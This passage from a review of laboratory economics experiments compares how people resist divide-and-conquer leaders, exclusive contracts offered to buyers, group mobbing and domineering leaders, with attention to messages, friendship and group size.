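Cason and Mui compared the first three rounds of each game with the later rounds, excluding the first 16 periods of the session. In the random-length games with messages, joint resistance followed 33.0 percent of divide-and-conquer transgressions in the early rounds and 16.3 percent in the later ones. In the eight-round games with messages, the figures were 26.4 and 11.3 percent. Under random matching with messages, the rate was 12.6 percent, also excluding the first 16 periods. Responders who stayed together resisted about two or three times as often as strangers early in a game, and about as often as strangers later.

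Cason and Mui explain the pattern with the two types of responder they had used for the single encounter. A beneficiary who dislikes the leader's gain can show this by challenging early. A selfish beneficiary would find this too costly, so the challenge reveals her type to the leader and the victim. The leader then makes her the victim, and the other responder reveals his or her own type by resisting or accepting the share. By the third round, everyone knows both responders' types. If both dislike the leader's gain, he stops. If either is selfish, he carries on with that person as the beneficiary, and nobody resists any more.

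In this account, even the groups that end up free of transgression first go through two rounds of it. If responders used Weingast's trigger strategies, leaders would never transgress, so there would be no early burst of resistance.

Resistance declined even in the random-length games, where the expected number of remaining rounds is the same after every round. It was higher in the early rounds in all six sessions of those games with messages. The decline therefore does not seem to come only from responders having less to gain from changing the leader's behaviour as the game nears its end, as in round seven of an eight-round game.

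Discouragement is harder to rule out. Even without any signalling, challenges would decline in much the same way if responders challenged alone, lost a franc and then gave up. But if signalling is at work, successful resistance should make a responder more willing to challenge again, because it shows that the other person is reliable. In the eight-round games without messages, the odds of a challenge were about 14 times as high for victims and 31 times as high for beneficiaries when both responders had challenged in the previous round as when neither had. These estimates are imprecise, and beneficiaries in the random-length games showed no such effect. The signalling account therefore fits the eight-round games better than the random-length games it was designed for.

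### Does talking still help people who know each other?

In every kind of repeated game, leaders transgressed less when responders could send messages, even though responders who have watched each other for several rounds might be expected to gain less from a message than strangers do. The gap was largest in the random-length games, where the transgression rate fell from 87.9 to 53.2 percent. With two-tailed tests, the differences in the random-length games and under random matching would be significant at the 5 percent level, but those in the 50-round and eight-round games would not.

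Messages also predicted a responder's next choice better than past behaviour did. Cason and Mui estimated the effects of both together and found that, in the eight-round and random-length games, behaviour in the previous round did little to help predict a beneficiary's choice once her message and the victim's were known. This is probably because messages are about the present round, while past conduct is ambiguous. A beneficiary who challenged last round may have done so to show that she could be trusted, or she may since have decided that challenging was too expensive.

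Repetition seems mainly to have made promises more reliable. When both responders signalled resistance, they went on to resist together 48 percent of the time under random matching and 64 to 70 percent of the time in the three kinds of repeated game. Beneficiaries signalled resistance no more often in the repeated games, where they did so after 27 to 34 percent of transgressions, than under random matching. That share probably understates their willingness, because beneficiaries who promised to resist and kept their word often ended the transgressions.

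Messages can greatly increase joint resistance to divide-and-conquer even before the responders have any history together. In the first round of the 50-round games, when responders knew they would spend the whole session together, joint resistance was 25.0 percent without messages and 80.6 percent with them.

Messages have another advantage over costly signals in a repeated game. A beneficiary who challenged the leader to show the victim that she could be trusted exposed herself to retaliation, because the leader saw every challenge. Since he did not see messages, she could use them to tell the victim her intention, learn the victim's in return, and risk becoming the next victim only when resistance had a good chance of success.

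One private message between strangers deterred leaders about as well as 50 rounds together without messages. Leaders transgressed 75.3 percent of the time with the message and 67.4 percent with the repeated rounds. The difference was not significant, but with so few sessions, that does not prove the two are equally effective. Leaders transgressed least when responders had both. *Coordinating Collective Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2008), an earlier version of the study, concluded that messages were the better way to coordinate resistance because they make it easier to identify people who are willing to pay to punish a violation of social norms.

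Cason and Mui infer that a leader who wants to divide and conquer has reason to discourage ongoing social contact among his subjects, even nonpolitical contact. People who meet regularly at a café or a religious service learn who would side with a victim, and the leader's strategy depends on their not knowing this. The experiment did not test this directly, because the responders had no contact outside the game. The inference also assumes that people learn about one another privately. If the leader can see who befriends whom, he can learn from the same contact whom to target.

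They planned a further experiment in which the leader could pay for a chance to read the responders' messages, to see whether the responders would also act together to stop him from reading them. Mui's publication list, which may not be current, includes no article reporting such an experiment.

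## Do buyers resist a seller who offers better terms to some of them?

In Cason and Mui's game, the experimenters fix the beneficiary's share at 1 franc, so the leader cannot choose how much to give her. A seller who wants to divide his customers can choose how much to offer each of them, and he divides them by paying some rather than by taking from anyone. Economists study this with exclusive contracts, in which a seller pays a buyer to promise not to deal with the seller's rivals.

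Many exclusive contracts serve ordinary purposes, such as protecting one firm's investment in its dealings with another, but some may exist only to keep a competitor out. Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, describes such an accusation against Dentsply, the dominant American maker of artificial teeth, over its agreements with dental wholesalers. From the 1950s, scholars of the Chicago School argued that no rational firm would pay for exclusivity just to shut out a rival. They reasoned that buyers lose more from the rival's absence than the firm gains, so the firm could not afford to compensate them. In 1991, Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley answered that the firm may need to compensate only some of the buyers, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston developed the argument in 2000.

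### How one signature can close a market

*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) uses a version with one seller and two buyers. A rival with lower costs would like to enter the market, but entry is expensive and profitable only if both buyers are free to buy from the rival. "Naked" means that the exclusive contracts do nothing except keep the rival out.

The payoffs come from a market in which each buyer wants 50 − p units at a price of p. A unit costs the seller 20 to make and the rival nothing. If the rival enters, it charges just under 20, and each buyer gains 450 points from her purchases. If the rival stays out, the seller charges 35 and earns 225 from each buyer, who gains only about 115. The experimenters added 50 points to everyone's earnings so that a seller who failed to keep the rival out would still earn something.

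The table gives the two buyers' earnings, where x₁ and x₂ are the payments that the seller offers them.

| | Buyer 2 signs | Buyer 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 signs | 165 + x₁, 165 + x₂ | 165 + x₁, 165 |
| Buyer 1 refuses | 165, 165 + x₂ | 500, 500 |

The seller earns 50 if both refuse. Otherwise he earns 500 minus the payments that buyers have accepted.

Each buyer loses 335 when the rival stays out, and the seller gains 450, so he can't profitably compensate both buyers. The Chicago argument would be right if he had to, but he can offer 336 to one buyer and nothing to the other. The first buyer then earns 501 by signing, which is more than she can earn by refusing, whatever the other buyer does. The seller keeps 164 instead of 50, and the other buyer's earnings fall from 500 to 165 even though she agreed to nothing.

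If the seller must make both buyers the same offer, he cannot afford one they are sure to accept. At any equal payment he can afford, the buyers are in a stag hunt, like the one two responders face when the leader has taken from both.

A seller who can approach the buyers one at a time should do best of all. If buyer 1 refuses, the seller will offer buyer 2 just over 335, she will sign, and buyer 1 will end up with 165 anyway. Buyer 1 can foresee this, so she should sign for 1 point, or even for nothing. Once she has signed, the seller has no reason to pay buyer 2, so in theory he keeps nearly the whole 500.

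### Equal and unequal offers

Boone and colleagues ran this game with 198 students at the University of Copenhagen in June 2010. The students played 20 rounds in fixed roles and earned €19 on average. The instructions called the roles "A-participant" and "B-participant". As in Cason and Mui's random-matching sessions, the experimenters regrouped people after every round within pools of three sellers and six buyers. No one played the rival, because the buyers' choices determined whether it entered. The 335 points a buyer stood to lose were worth about 90 euro cents.

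In one treatment the seller had to make both buyers the same offer. In another he could make them different offers at the same time, and both buyers saw both offers. In two further treatments he approached the buyers one after the other, and the second buyer knew whether the first had signed. She could see the size of the first offer in only one of these treatments.

| Type of offer | Rival kept out (%) | Payments when the rival stayed out | Seller's average earnings | Both buyers' average earnings |
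|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the same time | 53 | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Unequal, at the same time | 59 | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| One after the other, first offer visible | 81 | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| One after the other, first offer hidden | 74 | 261 | 194 | 693 |

When the offers came at the same time, letting the seller offer buyers different terms raised exclusion only from 53 to 59 percent, and the difference was not significant. According to Boone and colleagues, *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) had earlier found the same result among buyers who could not talk to each other. Both results are well short of the theoretical prediction that exclusion will occur every time when the terms can differ.

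Part of the reason is that most sellers did not divide and conquer. Only 27 percent of their pairs of offers included one above 335. Usually they made two middling offers, neither of them irresistible, and hoped that at least one buyer would be afraid to refuse. Sellers averaged 119 points from divide-and-conquer offers and 183 from the rest, and they did best, at 208, when both offers were between 36 and 235.

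This is one of the clearest conflicts with the collective resistance game, in which leaders soon gave up taking from both responders and used divide-and-conquer almost exclusively. The seller's ability to set the payment explains much of the difference. A buyer who refuses earns 500 if the other also refuses and 165 if not, so with an offer of x she should refuse only if she thinks the other's chance of refusing is above x ÷ 335. The average equal offer was 194 points, so the threshold was 58 percent. Buyers refused 65 percent of the time, so on average refusing was only slightly better than signing. In Cason and Mui's game, a victim needs only a one-in-six chance of help for a challenge to be worthwhile.

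A seller who gave buyers odds that favourable would need to offer only about 56 points. Few sellers offered so little, and those who did found that it was a mistake. The table shows the percentage of buyers who signed at each size of offer.

| Payment offered | Equal offers | Unequal, at the same time | First of two buyers, offer visible | First of two buyers, offer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
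| 0 to 35 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 36 to 135 | 5 | 31 | 43 | 31 |
| 136 to 235 | 36 | 40 | 63 | 60 |
| 236 to 335 | 48 | 54 | 82 | 69 |
| Above 335 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 100 |

When the seller made equal offers of 36 to 135 points, only 5 percent of buyers signed. These buyers coordinated at least as well as responders did when a leader took from both of them. The results of the two games are therefore consistent for stag hunts in which players lose little by holding out. The games differ because the seller can increase that loss, and the leader can't.

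The second column shows that unequal offers can still harm buyers somewhat. Nearly a third of buyers signed for 36 to 135 points when the offers could differ. The most likely reason is that a buyer with a small offer could often see that the other buyer had a larger one, expected her to take it, and settled for the small one.

### Offers made one after another

Approaching the buyers in turn did help the seller. Exclusion rose to 81 percent when the first offer was visible and 74 percent when it was hidden, and sellers earned more than in either of the simultaneous treatments. *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2014), the version in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*, has the same main findings: sequential offers exclude the rival more often and are expensive for the seller.

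Theory is wrong about how much the seller has to pay. Buyers who received the first offer almost never signed for less than 36 points, and sellers offered them 182 to 186 on average. Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, where proposers offer more because they expect people to resent small shares.

Resentment may not be needed to explain the refusals. The argument for accepting a low offer assumes that refusing is futile, and in the laboratory it wasn't. After the first buyer refused, the second signed only 51 percent of the time when the first offer had been visible and 43 percent when it had been hidden. At those rates, refusing earned the first buyer an average of about 329 points when the offer was visible, compared with 347 for signing at the average price. When the offer was hidden, refusing earned about 356 and signing 351. A first buyer who cared only about money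 and had learned how the others played would have been almost indifferent between signing and refusing.

Some second buyers did not sign because sellers offered them too little. More than a third of the offers to second buyers were 335 or less, and a second buyer earns at least as much by refusing such an offer. Even when sellers offered more than 335, at least a quarter of second buyers refused.

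Boone and colleagues also offer a bargaining account, in which the seller and each buyer split their joint gain from a signature evenly. If the first buyer has refused, the second buyer's signature is worth 115 points more to the pair than letting the rival in, so the second buyer would receive 335 plus half of 115, or 392.5. Working backward from there gives a first payment of about 196, close to what sellers offered. But offers to the second buyer at that stage averaged about 277, far below the prediction.

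Once the first buyer had signed, the second had no bargaining power. The first typically signed for around 200 points, while sellers offered the second an average of 4 to 6, and both paid the same monopoly price. The buyers alternated between going first and second, so no one was always last.

Boone and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should be more suspicious of firms that offer exclusive contracts to customers one after another than of firms that offer them to all customers at once. They argue that exclusive contracts can have good reasons behind them, but that those reasons seldom require approaching customers in sequence.

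The seller's advantage from approaching buyers in turn may depend on the buyers' earlier experience. In an earlier series of sessions, the same participants played first with equal offers and then with unequal ones, and approaching buyers in turn raised exclusion only if the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suspect that buyers who had done fairly well under equal offers came to expect the same, which made them harder to split. They regard these sessions as superseded by later ones, in which each person played under only one set of rules. In her review, Landeo still summarises their work using the earlier finding.

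### What happens when buyers can talk

Landeo and Spier's experiment had the same structure, with one seller and two buyers, but the seller chose from only four possible payments. In some sessions, the buyers could tell each other their intentions before deciding.

When the seller had to make equal offers, buyers who could talk to each other kept the market open more often and received more generous offers. Landeo writes that, in theory, communication should not have changed the exclusion rate. She also reports that Angela Smith (2011) ran another experiment with equal offers and found less exclusion when buyers could communicate.

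When the seller could make different offers, buyers who could talk received more divide-and-conquer offers than buyers who could not. Boone and colleagues' payoffs show why. Two middling offers work only if the buyers fail to coordinate on refusing them, which is less likely when they can talk. If buyers always coordinated, middling offers would earn the seller 50 points, while an offer of 336 to one buyer would still earn 164.

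Landeo and Spier found that among buyers who could talk to each other, exclusion was more common when the seller could offer different terms to different buyers than when he could not. This comparison doesn't show whether talking made buyers worse off when they faced unequal offers. Boone and colleagues attribute the gap to buyers coordinating better on refusal under equal offers. If they are right, talking helped buyers resist much more when offers had to be equal than when they could differ.

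In the collective resistance game, messages between responders made leaders transgress less. The messages did not push leaders towards divide-and-conquer, which they were already using nearly all the time. A leader who expects resistance can choose not to transgress and keep his 6 francs, whereas a seller has no reason to give up. He pays only for signatures, so he earns 50 points whether he makes no offers or both buyers refuse. Buyers who act together can make him pay more, but they cannot leave him worse off than if he had made no offers.

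The comparison is also limited because Landeo and Spier's buyers exchanged statements of intention, which resemble Cason and Mui's X and Y signals more than free conversation. A buyer with a poor offer might do better if she could argue with the buyer who has the good one.

### Secret offers

A leader's transgression is always public in Cason and Mui's game, but real contracts are often confidential. Secrecy could help either side. A buyer with a poor offer can't see that the other buyer has a good one, so she has less reason to despair, but she also can't tell whether refusing is hopeless.

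In the working-paper version of *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2008) reported that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude the rival at a profit. The published article's abstract omits this finding. Boone and colleagues also ran a simultaneous treatment in which neither buyer knew the other's offer. Exclusion was about as common as when offers were open or equal, and sellers paid significantly less for it than under equal offers. They describe this as very similar to Landeo and Spier's result, although paying less for the same amount of exclusion would seem to benefit the seller. The two findings may rest on different comparisons, one with open unequal offers and the other with equal offers.

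In theory, if each buyer sticks to her expectation of what the other was offered, the only equilibrium is for the seller to offer nothing and both buyers to sign. A secret agreement to refuse cannot last, because the seller could always offer one buyer 336 without the other knowing. Exclusion in the laboratory was far less complete.

When sellers approached buyers in turn, hiding the size of the first offer lowered exclusion from 81 to 74 percent, which was not a significant change. The second buyer still knew whether the first had signed, which was what mattered to her earnings. On this evidence, secrecy about amounts makes little difference. No experiment in which sellers approached buyers in turn tested the effect of hiding whether the first buyer had signed.

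### Does it matter who makes the offer?

In some of Landeo and Spier's sessions, a computer made the offers. It followed the pattern of offers that human sellers had made in an earlier session, and the buyers knew it was a computer. Any difference in how buyers responded would therefore come from the source of the offers, not their size.

In the published article, buyers who could communicate signed more often when a person had made the offer. Landeo's review suggests that buyers can see a human seller's offer as fair, or even kind, and return the favour by signing. They have no such reason to favour the rival, which is faceless and makes no offer. This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment recorded what buyers did and not how they felt about the seller.

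If this explanation is right, knowing that a person made the choice has opposite effects in the two games. Cason and Mui's model assumes that some responders resist because they resent a person who chose to take. In the contract game, a person chose to pay, and knowing this makes buyers more willing to accept the contract.

In a follow-up published in 2012, Landeo and Spier added a fourth participant as the rival, who made no decisions and earned money only if both buyers refused. Buyers still signed more readily for a human seller than for a computer. But when the rival could write freely to both buyers after they had seen their offers, fewer buyers signed, and sellers made better offers. Since the rival could promise the buyers nothing, the messages may have worked through sympathy, or because each buyer knew that the other had probably read the same plea to refuse. In the sessions with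 computer offers, the fourth participant's presence alone seems to have helped buyers settle on refusing.

### How many buyers have to sign

With two buyers, one signature is enough to keep the rival out. Smith varied the number of buyers and the share of them who had to sign for exclusion to succeed, always with equal offers. Landeo reports that the number of buyers had no significant effect, but that exclusion became less common when a larger share had to sign.

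A made-up example shows why the share matters. Suppose ten buyers decide independently and each has a 35 percent chance of signing, the rate among buyers with equal offers in Copenhagen. If the rival needs nine free buyers, two signatures will keep it out, and the seller gets them 91 percent of the time. If the rival needs only six, the seller needs five signatures and gets them only 25 percent of the time. With real buyers the gap would be wider, because a buyer has more reason to hold out when the seller needs five signatures than when it needs two.

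Landeo infers that exclusive contracts are most dangerous in industries where a newcomer has high fixed costs and needs a large share of the market to survive. The collective resistance game is an extreme case of this, because a single responder who acquiesces protects the leader completely.

### Why signing is easier than sharing in a theft

The second buyer's decision after the first has refused is the closest in these experiments to a beneficiary's. She knows that the rival will enter if she also refuses. When the first offer was visible, second buyers who signed at this stage accepted an average payment of 346 points, which brought their earnings to about 511 points instead of 500. They gained 11 points, or roughly 3 euro cents, while the first buyer lost 335 points.

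The theories that the third section applied to the beneficiary imply that a second buyer should refuse the seller's offer more readily than a beneficiary joins a challenge. She should refuse if she values each point the other buyer earns at more than 0.03 of her own, compared with 0.4 for a beneficiary who joins a challenge. Resentment of the seller of about 0.11 per point would also be enough, compared with 0.25 for resentment of the leader. Dislike of inequality never leads a beneficiary to resist, but it favours refusing here if β is above about 0.09. Concern for the group's total also favours refusing, because the seller and buyers together earn 1,050 if the rival enters and 830 if it doesn't, whereas joint resistance to a leader shrinks the total.

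Yet 70 to 75 percent of second buyers with offers above 335 signed. The share who refused was about the same as the share of beneficiaries who challenged in Cason and Mui's most resistant treatments without free conversation, but the buyers who refused gave up far less and did far more for the other person. If people brought the same concern for others to both games, many more buyers should have refused. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different students in different countries playing for different stakes, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.4 is wide.

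The most likely explanation is that signing a contract doesn't look like wronging anyone. The beneficiary's extra franc comes from money the leader has just taken from the victim, whereas a buyer who signs receives the seller's own money. The other buyer misses out on a lower price that she has never paid. She does so because the rival stays away, not because anyone visibly acts against her. Both experiments used neutral wording, so the difference would have to come from how the payoffs arise rather than from words like "theft" or "deal".

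No experiment has yet isolated the effect of how the transaction is presented. One could do so by keeping every number in the contract game and changing only the sequence. Each buyer would start with 500 points, and the seller would propose to take 335 from both unless both objected, while offering a partial refund to a buyer who did not object. If refusals rose well above 30 percent, buyers' indifference to each other would depend more on how the transaction is presented than on how much the excluded buyer loses.

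## Do friendship, numbers and the difficulty of winning change resistance?

The people in Cason and Mui's experiments never learned who else was in their group, and both responders always had to act to defeat the leader. Outside the laboratory, people who face the same ruler or employer often know each other, usually number more than two, and can sometimes win without everyone's help. Other experimenters have varied these conditions.

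### Friends and strangers

Reuben and van Winden (2007), in *Social Ties and Coordination on Negative Reciprocity*, recruited 189 people, almost all students at the University of Amsterdam, and required each to bring someone they knew. They formed groups of one leader and two responders, and gave everyone 10 euros. The leader chose one percentage to take from both responders. Each responder could then destroy any part of her own 10 euros, which left less for the leader to take. The two responders had come together in some groups and were strangers in others. Each group played once, and the responders could not communicate.

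If the leader in the Amsterdam experiment takes 80 percent, a responder who destroys everything gives up the 2 euros she would have kept and costs him 8. A beneficiary in Cason and Mui's game likewise gives up 2 francs to cost the leader 8. But each responder in Amsterdam could punish the leader alone, nobody got any money back by doing so, and the leader could not favour one responder over the other. The experiment can show whether a friend's presence makes people more willing to give up money to resist, but not whether friends would turn down a bribe.

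Leaders took on average 58.6 percent from strangers and 62.3 percent from friends, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Responders' reactions differed much more between the two groups.

| Percent | Strangers | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Responders who destroyed something | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Share of responders' money destroyed | 13.2 | 29.4 |
| Responders who destroyed something, when the leader took more than average | 33.3 | 78.6 |
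| Share of money destroyed, when the leader took more than average | 32.8 | 67.3 |

When the leader took less than average, friends and strangers behaved alike. In an earlier experiment with only one responder, 37.5 percent destroyed something. So people paired with a stranger seem to have resisted less than people on their own, and people paired with a friend about as much or slightly more. This comparison is rough because the results come from separate experiments.

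Leaders who took more than average from strangers earned 11.5 percent more than leaders who took less, but among leaders of groups of friends, those who took more than average earned 21.4 percent less. Leaders did not foresee this difference, although the instructions explained how the experimenters had formed the groups. About the same proportion took a high share from friends as from strangers. Each leader made only one decision, so they could not learn from the result.

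Friends also acted together more often. When at least one responder destroyed something, the two chose similar amounts (within 10 percentage points) 42.8 percent of the time if they were friends and 8.3 percent if they were strangers. Every stranger who destroyed anything had a partner who destroyed nothing, but this could be chance, because only 12 strangers destroyed anything. If those 12 had been scattered at random among the 28 pairs, the probability that no two were in the same pair would be about one in five.

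Friends coordinate better partly because they can predict each other's choices. Reuben and van Winden asked responders in the groups of strangers to guess what their partner would do, and how their own friend, who was playing in another group, would respond to the share that group's leader had taken. Among those who expected some destruction, 30.8 percent guessed their friend's choice accurately and only 4.8 percent guessed their partner's. A shared taste for punishment cannot be the whole explanation, because it would make friends' choices more alike but would not make friends destroy more on average.

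### What anger led people to do

Responders rated their emotions on a seven-point scale after learning how much the leader would take and before deciding what to destroy. Those who destroyed money reported more anger, contempt and irritation. Anger was stronger when the leader took more, and when he took more than the responder had expected. It did not detectably depend on how far he exceeded the share the responder considered fair. If this holds elsewhere, a leader who has always taken a lot may provoke less resistance than one who suddenly starts to.

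Friends were not noticeably angrier than strangers. By Reuben and van Winden's measure, 51 percent of friends and 45 percent of strangers were angry. But 62.5 percent of angry friends destroyed something, compared with 35 percent of angry strangers. Among people who were not angry, the rates were about 12 and 13 percent.

After deciding, responders also reported how they felt about each other. Strangers who had destroyed more than their partner were angrier and more disappointed than friends in the same position. Friends who had destroyed less than their partner felt worse than friends who had destroyed the same amount. Reuben and van Winden conclude that angry strangers are afraid of being the only one to punish, while angry friends want to punish together. This explanation assumes that responders anticipated these feelings, since they reported them only after choosing. Friends would also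 meet again after the session, and someone who had destroyed nothing might have had to explain why.

Friendship could matter even more in Cason and Mui's game, because a victim could pay her friend afterwards for joining the resistance, which strangers could not arrange. Reuben and van Winden asked participants whether they meant to share their earnings, and those who did coordinated no better than the rest. But resistance in their game recovered no money, so participants had no gains from it to share.

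### When winning is easy, hard or impossible

In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) varied how difficult it was to defeat the person in charge. They put 256 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland into groups of four, each with one proposer and three responders. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds, but participants did not know how many there would be.

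In each round the proposer divided 100 points. He could keep up to 70, and the responders shared the rest equally, so each got at least 10. Each responder could then put up to 10 of her points into a common pot. A larger pot raised the chance that the proposer would lose everything he had kept in that round, up to 95 percent. Responders lost the points they put in and kept the rest, whether or not they won. Nobody saw how much any one person had contributed.

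The experiment had four conditions:

- In the easy condition, one responder could give enough to have a good chance of winning.
- In the medium condition, the chance rose in proportion to the pot.
- In the hard condition, the responders were likely to win only if all three gave the maximum.
- In the impossible condition, there was no pot.

The proposer had to give all three responders the same amount and could not reward one for deserting the others, so the experiment tests resistance but not divide-and-conquer.

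| Condition | Proposer kept | Each responder received | Rounds the responders won | Proposer earned | Each responder earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 48.8 | 17.1 | none possible | 50.1 | 16.6 |
| Hard | 47.6 | 17.5 | 5 of 288 | 48.0 | 14.8 |
| Medium | 37.4 | 20.9 | 51 of 216 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Easy | 34.2 | 21.9 | 120 of 360 | 22.5 | 19.9 |

Points are averages per round. The earnings cover all 20 rounds, including the first, which the experimenters divided 70–10–10–10, and the other columns cover rounds 3 to 20. The responders' success rates work out at 2, 24 and 33 percent. The article reports 2, 16 and 38 percent, apparently because its calculation uses the same number of rounds for every condition, even though the number of groups varied.

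Proposers shared more equally when resistance was easier. The difference was visible as soon as the experimenters introduced the pot in the third round, before anyone had used it. Proposers in that round gave away 67 points on average in the easy condition and 49 in the impossible condition. Part of this gap already existed in the second round, when no proposer knew that resistance would be possible. The averages then were 56 and 46, a difference that could have arisen by chance. From the second round to the third, offers rose by about 11 points in the easy condition, 7 in the hard, and 3 in both the medium and impossible conditions, so the immediate effect is fairly clear only when resistance was easy.

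By contrast, proposers offered about the same after losing a round as after winning one. Responders recovered nothing by winning, so resistance could benefit them only by improving later offers, and it did not. They earned less when resistance was hard than when it was impossible, because they got nearly the same offers and spent points on resistance that almost never worked. The group earned 100 points per round when resistance was impossible, about 92 when it was hard, 88 in the medium condition and 82 when it was easy. The threat of resistance helped responders, but actual resistance left everyone with fewer points, as joint resistance does in Cason and Mui's game.

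### Willingness to resist and willingness to accept

Difficulty barely changed how often responders contributed to the pot, which they did 28 percent of the time in the easy condition, 26 percent in the medium and 27 percent in the hard. But those who contributed gave more as difficulty rose, averaging 3.8 points in the easy condition, 7.3 in the medium and 8.2 in the hard. They evidently understood that a small contribution was useless when winning was hard.

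Responders may have tried equally often across conditions because two effects offset each other. Those in the hard condition received worse offers than those in the easy condition, so they had more to object to, but they also had less hope of success. When Gordon and Puurtinen looked only at the greediest offers, which left each responder with 10 to 13 points, responders contributed after 54 percent of them in the easy condition, 50 percent in the medium and 40 percent in the hard.

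As the rounds went by, it also took a worse offer to make responders in the hard condition contribute. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about proposers, because responders could react only to the offers they got, and offers differed between conditions. A cleaner test would show every responder the same set of offers.

After the game, proposers in the impossible condition said, on average, that a fair amount for a proposer to keep was 45 points, while those in the easy condition said 30. The study had too few groups to establish that difference, but it fits the article's title. Responders gave figures between 30 and 36 in every condition.

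### Groups that agree on a victim

People who can coordinate against a leader can also coordinate against a member of their own group. Abbink and Doğan (2019) tested this in *How to choose your victim* with a "mobbing game". In each round, each member of a group of four can nominate one other member or nobody. If three members nominate the fourth, he loses his payoff and each of them gets a bonus. Otherwise everyone receives the normal payoff, so a failed nomination costs nothing.

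*Mobs rule in the economics laboratory* (2020), a blog post, reports the main results of Abbink and Doğan's experiment with 860 people in Amsterdam and Cologne. Groups played 20 rounds and mobbed someone 74.1 percent of the time when the bonus was high, 45.0 percent when it was medium, 16.6 percent when it was low and 6.3 percent when there was none. Usually two players happened to nominate the same person and the third joined them in the next round. Players could have shared the loss by taking turns as the victim, but hardly any groups did. With the high bonus, 13 of 17 groups mobbed the same person at least half the time.

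Some people might join a mob because they fear being its next target. To test this, Abbink and Doğan made one player immune. Mobbing required the votes of everyone except the victim, so if fear were the motive, the immune player should often have blocked it by not joining. But immune players nominated victims more often than others did, and mobbing was no less common. In Cason and Mui's repeated games, a beneficiary who resists risks becoming the next victim, so she may plausibly acquiesce out of fear. The mobbing game suggests that many people would join in the exploitation even without that threat.

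Players who were richer or poorer than the rest, or whom the experimenters had given a different colour, were also more likely to become victims. Making one player richer raised the rate of mobbing from 45.0 to 71.1 percent, while making one poorer left it about the same but helped the others agree on whom to pick. A follow-up project, *mobbing game*, found that letting players communicate reduced nominations but had no significant effect on how often mobs succeeded.

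Three people had to agree in the mobbing game, and three usually had to agree in Gordon and Puurtinen's hard condition. They did so 45 percent of the time in the mobbing game with a medium bonus and 2 percent of the time in the hard condition. Requiring everyone to join therefore doesn't prevent collective action by itself. Mobbing pays every participant and a failed attempt is free, whereas resistance costs each participant something and a failed attempt is expensive.

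### Replacing a domineering leader

In *Banding together to avoid exploitation* (2024), Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues report three studies, with 1,246 participants in all, comparing "dominant" leaders, who rely on intimidation and control, with leaders whom people follow for their skill. In a classroom role-play, students cast more votes against a leader's proposal when the leader had scored high on a dominance questionnaire. In an online study, people who read a threatening note from their supposed leader wanted to replace him more than people who read a supportive one.

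The remaining study comes closest to the resistance game. The researchers put 494 online workers into pairs, gave each pair a description of a leader, and let the two chat for five minutes. A pair could replace its leader only if both members voted to. If just one did, the leader would stay, learn who had voted against him, and could hold it against that person when he divided the group's money. Of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader, 27 voted him out, compared with none of the 118 pairs with the other kind of leader. Of those 27 pairs, 22 had explicitly agreed in the chat to do so.

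The leaders were fictional and had not taken anything when people voted, so the study measures reactions to a description. But it shows how much conversation can align people's choices. In another 16 pairs under dominant leaders, only one partner voted for replacement, so about 27 percent of individuals voted against the leader. Both partners did so in 21 percent of pairs, compared with about 7 percent if they had decided independently.

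### What happens as the number of responders grows

If everyone must join, each additional responder makes success less likely. If each responder independently challenges 60 percent of the time, all will challenge 36 percent of the time in a group of two, 22 percent in a group of three and 8 percent in a group of five. The results of Gordon and Puurtinen's hard condition are consistent with independent choices. Responders contributed 27 percent of the time, so three acting independently would all have contributed in 2 percent of rounds, which is about how often they won.

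Larger groups also give each responder less reason to challenge. In Cason and Mui's game, which has two responders, a victim can gain by challenging if there is a one-in-six chance that the other will join. If the payoffs stayed the same and everyone had to join for a challenge to succeed, she would need to think each of the others was 41 percent likely to join in a group of three, 64 percent in a group of five and 80 percent in a group of nine.

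A lower threshold can reverse the effect of numbers. The table shows how often resistance would succeed if responders decided independently.

| Responders | All must join, each 60% likely | More than half must join, each 60% likely | More than half must join, each 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

When resistance succeeds only if more than half the group joins, adding people raises the chance of success if each person is more than 50% likely to challenge, and lowers it if each is less than 50% likely. In a large group, a small change in people's willingness to challenge can therefore decide the outcome.

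The threshold also determines how many people a leader must buy off. Suppose there are five responders and, as in Cason and Mui's game, the leader takes 6 from each victim, loses half of it, and pays 1 to each beneficiary. If all five must challenge to defeat him, he needs only one beneficiary and can gain 11 by taking from the other four. If any three can defeat him, he needs three beneficiaries and can gain only 3 by taking from the other two. If any one responder can defeat him, he would have to pay all five and have nobody to take from. In experiments on exclusive contracts, sellers likewise kept rivals out less often when they needed a larger share of buyers to sign.

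A drawback of lower thresholds is that people can leave the work to others. A selfish victim who pays 1 to challenge and gets back 6 if the challenge succeeds should join only if her choice has more than a one-in-six chance of deciding the result. If each of the others is 60 percent likely to join, her choice is decisive 35 percent of the time when three of five must join, but only 16 percent of the time when eight of 15 must, so in the larger group she would stay out. This problem doesn't arise when everyone is needed, because the challenge fails without her.

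All these figures assume that people decide independently, but friends and people who have talked to each other do not. If five responders must all challenge to succeed, and each is 60 percent likely to do so, they succeed 8 percent of the time when they decide independently and 60 percent of the time when they always make the same choice. Social ties and conversation should therefore matter more as the number of people who must act together grows.

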